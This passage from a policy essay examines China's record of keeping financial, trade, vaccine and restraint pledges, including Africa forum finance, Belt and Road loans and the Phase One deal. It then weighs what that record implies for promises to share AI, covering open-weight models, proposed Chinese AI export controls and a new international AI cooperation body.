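In 2021, President Erdoğan issued a decree withdrawing Turkey from a European treaty on violence against women, although parliament had approved the treaty unanimously. Turkey's highest administrative court upheld the decree the next year. A president facing stronger institutions might have had to ask parliament first.

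Yet Turkey has stayed in NATO, and it has mostly kept a 2016 agreement to hold back migrants in return for €6 billion from the European Union. In early 2020 it briefly encouraged migrants to cross into Greece while it was seeking more European support. Erdoğan had reason to keep the agreement because Europe could still offer him money and trade, but a leader who dominated AI might need neither.

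## How China has kept its technology and finance pledges

China's leaders have never had to get around checks like these, because the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts. China's record therefore gives some idea of how well a state keeps its promises without such checks. Most of its pledges to other countries are about money, and they are hard to track because reports often mix up three figures: the sum a leader announces at a summit, the value of the contracts that lenders and borrowers later sign, and the money that China actually pays out. The contracts are often worth much less than the announced sum, and outsiders can seldom see how much China pays out.

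### Money for Africa

China usually announces a package of support every three years at the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation. It promised $60 billion in both 2015 and 2018, and $40 billion in 2021, according to allAfrica (2024). The 2024 pledge was 360 billion yuan, or $50.7 billion. Nanyang Technological University's *China signals a renewed commitment to Africa* (2024) divides it into 210 billion yuan of credit, 80 billion of assistance and at least 70 billion of investment.

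Only the assistance resembles a gift, and part of it is lending too. Boston University's *Back in Action* (2024) explains that China's aid budget covers grants, interest-free loans and loans at 1% to 2% interest. The Diplomat's *Forum on China-Africa Cooperation 2024* (2024) points out that much of the total will probably go through Chinese companies and local governments rather than through African treasuries.

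Loan totals are too harsh a test of whether China kept its November 2021 pledge of $40 billion to Africa. The pledge consisted of $10 billion each in credit lines, trade finance, company investment and reserve assets from the International Monetary Fund, so at most half of it was ordinary lending. Chinese loans to Africa came to only $7.2 billion from 2021 to 2023, according to RANE (2024), a risk-analysis firm, but the first of those three years was nearly over when China made the pledge.

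Lending totals can also overstate how well China has kept its pledges. Chinese lending to Africa peaked in 2016 at nearly $30 billion, according to Oxford Analytica, which would have covered half of the 2015 pledge in one year. But researchers at Johns Hopkins University told the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian that their loan figures were not evidence that China had fulfilled its forum pledges. The figures include commercial loans that were never part of the pledges, and $19 billion of such loans to Angola inflated the 2016 total.

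Nobody outside the Chinese government can say what share of the forum money arrived, but China has clearly become much less willing to lend. Its loans to Africa fell to $2.1 billion in 2024, more than 90% below their peak (Onukwue, 2026, *China pulls back on funding African projects*). Xi Jinping was in power throughout the decline, so having the same ruler did not sustain the lending. Borrowers' debt was part of the reason. By April 2024, 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to the Center for Global Development. Brookings also cites China's slowing economy and its worries about repayment.

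China has a better record with things it builds itself. In 1967 it agreed to build a railway linking Zambia's copper mines to the Tanzanian coast, and it finished the line ahead of schedule in 1975, although it was then very poor and in the middle of the Cultural Revolution. It also gave the African Union a headquarters worth about $200 million, which opened in 2012. Six years later the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's computers had been sending data to Shanghai every night, which China denied. A government that was offered a free Chinese AI system would have similar worries about its data, and it might have them about an American system too.

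### Belt and Road loans and their contracts

The Belt and Road Initiative, which Xi launched in 2013, finances roads, ports, power stations and other projects abroad. AidData, a research lab at an American university, has the fullest count of China's overseas finance, which covers much more than the Belt and Road. *Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces $2.2 trillion of loans and grants between 2000 and 2023, across more than 30,000 projects and activities. The largest recipient was the United States, according to The Jakarta Post's *US is the biggest recipient of Chinese loans, study shows* (2025).

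The total consists mainly of signed commitments, and China never promised an overall sum to compare it with. Still, it shows that China can provide finance on close to the scale that a promise to share AI dominance might require. China can also hide much of that finance. Parks told William & Mary (2025), the lab's university, that the portfolio was two to four times larger than earlier estimates suggested.

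*How China Lends* (2021), by Anna Gelpern, Sebastian Horn and colleagues, examined 100 loan contracts between Chinese state lenders and governments in 24 countries. Many of the contracts forbid the borrower to reveal the terms. Close to three quarters keep the debt out of collective restructuring by the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments. About 30% require the borrower to keep money, often revenue from the project or from exports, in an account the lender can draw on after a default. Some let the lender demand immediate repayment if the borrower breaks off diplomatic relations with China.

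These clauses are little evidence of whether China would deliver a gift, because with a loan the borrower is the one who may renege. If China lends $100 million, the borrower has the money and China needs a way to get it back. If China instead promises a gift of $20 million a year for five years, the recipient has $20 million after the first payment and no security for the other $80 million, a risk that a standard Chinese loan contract does not address.

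The special accounts show that Chinese banks hold a borrower's money when they can, rather than rely on its reputation. A country that gave up its own AI programme in return for Chinese payments could likewise ask China to put several years of payments in escrow.

### The Philippines and Central and Eastern Europe

In October 2016 President Rodrigo Duterte visited Beijing and announced his "separation" from the United States. His government said he had secured $24 billion in Chinese investment and loans, but most of this consisted of nonbinding memoranda. By early 2022 the two main loans signed, for an irrigation scheme and a dam, came to about $273 million, roughly 1% of the announced total. China also paid for and completed two bridges in Manila. In 2023 the Philippines gave up on Chinese funding for three railways worth about $5 billion.

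Slow approvals on the Philippine side explain some of the delay in China's promised financing. But Duterte had already given China what it wanted by setting aside an international ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, and he had no way to make it move faster. A smaller state would be in the same position after accepting another state's lead in AI.

China offered Central and Eastern Europe a $10 billion credit line in 2012. The loans usually needed a state guarantee, and EU members could get cheaper money from Brussels, so most of the borrowing was in the western Balkans. Serbia got a new bridge over the Danube, and Montenegro got the first stretch of a motorway, which was finished three years late and left the country with a debt of $944 million. In 2021, Lithuania left the group of countries that cooperated with China, and Estonia and Latvia followed in 2022.

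Large investment came later, and mostly to Hungary, which received 44% of all Chinese direct investment in Europe in 2023, according to the research groups Rhodium and MERICS. Chinese battery and car makers wanted factories inside the European market and would probably have built them somewhere in the region without any pledge.

### Vaccines

In August 2021 Xi said China would try to provide two billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine to the world that year. China says it did, but Bridge Consulting, a Beijing firm that tracked shipments, later counted about 1.65 billion delivered. The gap may partly reflect vaccine that China shipped in bulk for other countries to bottle. Either way, China came close to its target. Its doses also reached countries such as Chile and Indonesia in early 2021, when few others were available, although they protected people less well than the best Western vaccines.

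China sold most of the COVID-19 vaccine doses it supplied to other countries. In November 2021, Xi promised to give Africa 600 million doses and to provide another 400 million through joint production. China's donations worldwide came to about 330 million, a little over half of what he had promised to give Africa alone. By August 2022, China's foreign minister reported that 189 million doses had reached African countries since the pledge. Demand had fallen by then, as it had for the doses that rich democracies promised.

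### The Phase One trade deal

In January 2020 China signed a trade agreement with the United States, pledging to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at 2017 levels, or $502.4 billion in all. It bought $288.8 billion, according to the final count by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American research institute (The Jakarta Post, 2022).

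China bought 57% of what it had committed to buy under its trade deal with the US. This was less than the $302.4 billion it would have bought at 2017 levels, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion it had promised. Mullen reports in *US-China trade deal a 'historic failure'* that China did best on farm goods, reaching 83% of the target. China also kept some promises unrelated to purchases, such as letting American financial firms own their Chinese businesses outright.

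Chad Bown, the economist who made the count, doesn't blame China alone. He considered the target unrealistic, and the additional purchases due in 2021 were over 60% larger than those due in 2020, according to WITA's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*. The pandemic began within weeks of the signing. Bown also estimated that American exports to China would have been 19% higher without the trade war or the deal, according to FreightWaves' *Grading Trump’s China trade deal*.

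In the 2020 Phase One trade deal, China promised in writing to buy set amounts of American goods and services. The United States was the stronger country and could retaliate, and anyone could check China's purchases in monthly trade figures. China still fell more than $200 billion short, and the United States left most of its existing tariffs in place.

### Two promises of restraint

On 25 September 2015, during a visit to Washington, Xi made two promises that resemble a pledge not to misuse an advantage. He and President Obama agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. He also said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea where it was building airstrips.

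China seems to have kept its hacking promise for a while. FireEye, an American security company, counted around 60 intrusions a month by Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. Much of the drop came before the agreement, after the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Obama was also threatening sanctions when Xi agreed. In November 2018 a senior American intelligence official said that China was well outside the agreement's terms. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less cooperation to lose.

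The promise about the Spratlys failed sooner. By December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project at a Washington think tank, had found anti-aircraft guns and other weapons on all seven of China's outposts there. China added missiles in 2018. It said the weapons were defensive and that American patrols had made them necessary. Xi's wording left room for this because he had stated only an intention and had not defined his terms.

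### The record side by side

| Pledge | Date | Announced | Signed | Paid or delivered | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa forum | 2021 | $40 billion | $7.2 billion in loans, 2021–2023 | No public total | RANE |
| Africa forum | 2024 | $50.7 billion | Pledge runs to 2027 | Pledge runs to 2027 | – |
| Belt and Road and other finance | 2000–2023 | No overall sum | $2.2 trillion, mainly commitments | No public total | Parks and colleagues |
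| The Philippines | 2016 | $24 billion | About $273 million in the two main loans by early 2022 | Two bridges, irrigation | Philippine government |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 2012 | $10 billion in credit | Mostly Balkan projects | No public total | Governments in the region |
| Vaccines for the world | 2021 | 2 billion doses | Mostly sales contracts | About 1.65 billion | Bridge Consulting |
| Vaccines for Africa | 2021 | 1 billion doses | – | 189 million by August 2022 | Chinese foreign ministry |
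| Phase One purchases | 2020 | $502.4 billion | $502.4 billion | $288.8 billion | The Jakarta Post |
| No commercial hacking | 2015 | Joint statement | No treaty | Fewer intrusions until about 2017 | FireEye, American officials |
| No militarisation of the Spratlys | 2015 | Spoken intention | Nothing | Weapons on all seven outposts by 2016 | Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative |

China kept its pledges most reliably when it was selling something or when its own companies did the building. Its worst record was on its pledge of restraint in the Spratlys, where it gained a military advantage by breaking its word and faced little penalty.

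Democracies have made a few similar promises. In 2005 the G8, a group of seven large democracies and Russia, promised to raise aid to Africa by $25 billion a year by 2010. The OECD, which tracks aid, found that less than half of the increase arrived. China's record with loans seems no worse, though aid and loans are different things.

The United States delivered a larger share of its pledged vaccine donations than China did. In 1991, Japan accepted that foreign firms expected to have more than 20% of its semiconductor market by the end of 1992, and their share reached 20.2% just in time. But that target was far more modest than the purchasing target China accepted, and Japan relied on American troops for its defence.

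The closest American parallel to China's conduct in the Spratlys is a communiqué of August 1982, in which the United States told China that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels and that it intended to reduce them gradually. Ten years later President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to the island. American officials said the promise had depended on China's peaceful intentions towards Taiwan, much as China blamed American patrols for its conduct in the Spratlys.

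The largest items can't be compared fairly, because democracies have no state banks lending on China's scale, and China has never had a lead in a decisive technology like the American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s. The few cases that do match don't show that either kind of government keeps such promises better.

### What China has promised on AI

China's AI pledges have so far been small or vague. In September 2024 it presented a plan at the United Nations to help developing countries use AI, which included ten training workshops by the end of 2025. China held one in Shanghai that month and another in Beijing the following May. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang released a 13-point plan for global AI governance, which included shared infrastructure and open-source software. The plan addressed all countries and committed China to no specific amount of money and hardly any dates, so it would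 be difficult to show that China had broken it.

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and China counted 38 founding members by August. The international relations scholar Anna Sytnik describes the agreement's terms in her Kommersant article *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). Each member has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, and members settle disputes by consultation, with no binding arbitration.

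In November China became the first member to ratify the agreement creating a world AI cooperation organisation, when its legislature approved it, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Russia accepted the agreement on 18 November, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported. On 10 November the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

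The council cannot decide who gets China's best models, which makes its members' equal votes much less useful. The agreement has no arbitration, so a member could only complain if China broke its promises. It also leaves out military AI, so it offers no assurance about the uses of AI that other states fear most.

Sytnik reports that, around the launch, China also offered developing countries 5,000 training places, centres for applying AI and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These pledges are specific enough to check, and flood-prone countries may value the warnings highly. But they would cost China very little to keep, so they are weak evidence of whether it would keep an expensive promise.

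### Models that China cannot take back

Chinese companies have shared far more AI than their government has promised to share. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others publish the weights of many of their models. Developers can download these models, run them on their own machines and adapt them (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

Once somebody in Nairobi has copied the weights, the model runs there without a connection to China. The developer can delete the original files, change the licence for later versions or go bankrupt, and the copy will still work. Nobody can switch it off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in response to the American order of June 2026. In the inequality, G is zero for a released model because the developer has nothing left to withhold.

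Allies of the United States already depend on Chinese open models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a partly government-funded model that was Japan's largest at launch, was built on a DeepSeek model. Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

However, a copy is expensive to run and becomes outdated. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of fast memory, which requires a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, and serving a whole country would take many such servers. If developers abroad release a better generation every six months and China stops sharing, the copy will be four generations behind after two years. A state that wanted to exploit its lead in AI would care about the newest models, which it can withhold.

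On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export a model's core technology, including its weights, if the model was trained with at least 10^26 calculations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on some measure of capability. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the training threshold, but four have passed the parameter threshold, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

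The draft is milder than it sounds. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain, that companies publishing new weights may get automatic authorisation, and that foreigners could keep using Chinese models over a network without a licence. Within days, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration that the government now requires, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

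But a ministry can withdraw automatic authorisation, as Catherine Thorbecke points out in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*. She argues that Beijing is letting the models out while showing that it could stop them. The commerce ministry has also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the new AI organisation, in answers that the Chinese technology site ITHome reprinted. This is generous to members, but it also gives China a benefit it can withdraw from any member that displeases it.

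Some companies are already holding back. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models. There are good safety reasons to weaken a model that anyone can download, and a company may keep weights private simply to earn more.

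The top-ten condition is the most worrying part of the draft for other states, because scrutiny begins when a model becomes one of the best in the world. ChinaTalk describes Chinese companies as fast followers that gave up revenue for trust and users abroad. A company that is behind has much to gain by sharing, and a government has little reason to stop it. Open weights are therefore weak evidence of what China would allow if it led, although they are strong evidence of what its companies do while catching up.

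Chinese companies chose to publish their AI models' weights, and the state had not promised that they would, so the releases are not evidence of a kept promise. American companies, notably Meta, have published weights too.

The American and Chinese governments have behaved more alike on access to AI than their constitutions would suggest. The Chinese ministries acted immediately and without the legislature, as the Commerce Department did in June, although their order has so far only required exporters to register. The American order covered the world's leading models, and China may be stricter once it has such models.

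### What could bind Beijing

Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). People disapproved more when the government did nothing after explicitly threatening to use force than when it had made no such threat. However, they approved of tough but vague talk even when the government did not act on it, and they were more content with restraint if the government said that China would succeed later.

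In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents about a government that retreats in a dispute over islands. Respondents found the retreat more acceptable when given certain explanations, including an appeal to China's peaceful character and mediation by the United Nations. They were less willing to excuse giving way to American military threats. A government that controls the news can usually choose its explanation, so A in the inequality is real but fairly easy to reduce.

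Both experiments concern disputes that stir national pride, not payments to foreigners. Many Chinese people already resent their government's spending abroad, and internet users mock Xi with a rude pun about scattering money. In August 2018, police entered the home of Sun Wenguang, a retired professor, while he was criticising Chinese spending in Africa live on Voice of America.

His treatment shows how an autocracy can keep funding an unpopular promise. But if the government changes its mind, nobody can campaign to keep the promise either, and a Chinese court would not order the payments to resume.

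As for the party elite, Weeks's argument about autocrats who have colleagues to fear applied better to China before Xi removed his rivals and his term limit. Some powerful people do benefit from China's promises abroad. State construction companies, for instance, earn money from Belt and Road projects and have reason to want more of them. A promise to give away AI models or cash would have fewer such supporters.

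In theory, the party's long rule should make it careful of its reputation, and the Africa forum has met regularly under three Chinese leaders since 2000. Hong Kong is the main evidence against this. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that the territory's way of life would stay unchanged for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2020 China's legislature imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, and Britain declared that China had breached the treaty. The same party had ruled China throughout. Britain could do little beyond offering Hong Kong residents a path to citizenship.

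Xi can also reverse himself quickly. He defended his strict COVID-19 policy at the party congress in October 2022, and the government abandoned it within two months. Protests and a failing economy pushed him to change course, but he needed no vote and never had to explain the change to an opposition. His position on AI leaves him similar room to change course. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi called for openness and sharing in a July 2026 speech, but also for security and control. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

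Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor, so Lipson's point about autocrats' unpredictable successors may soon matter for any promise Xi makes.
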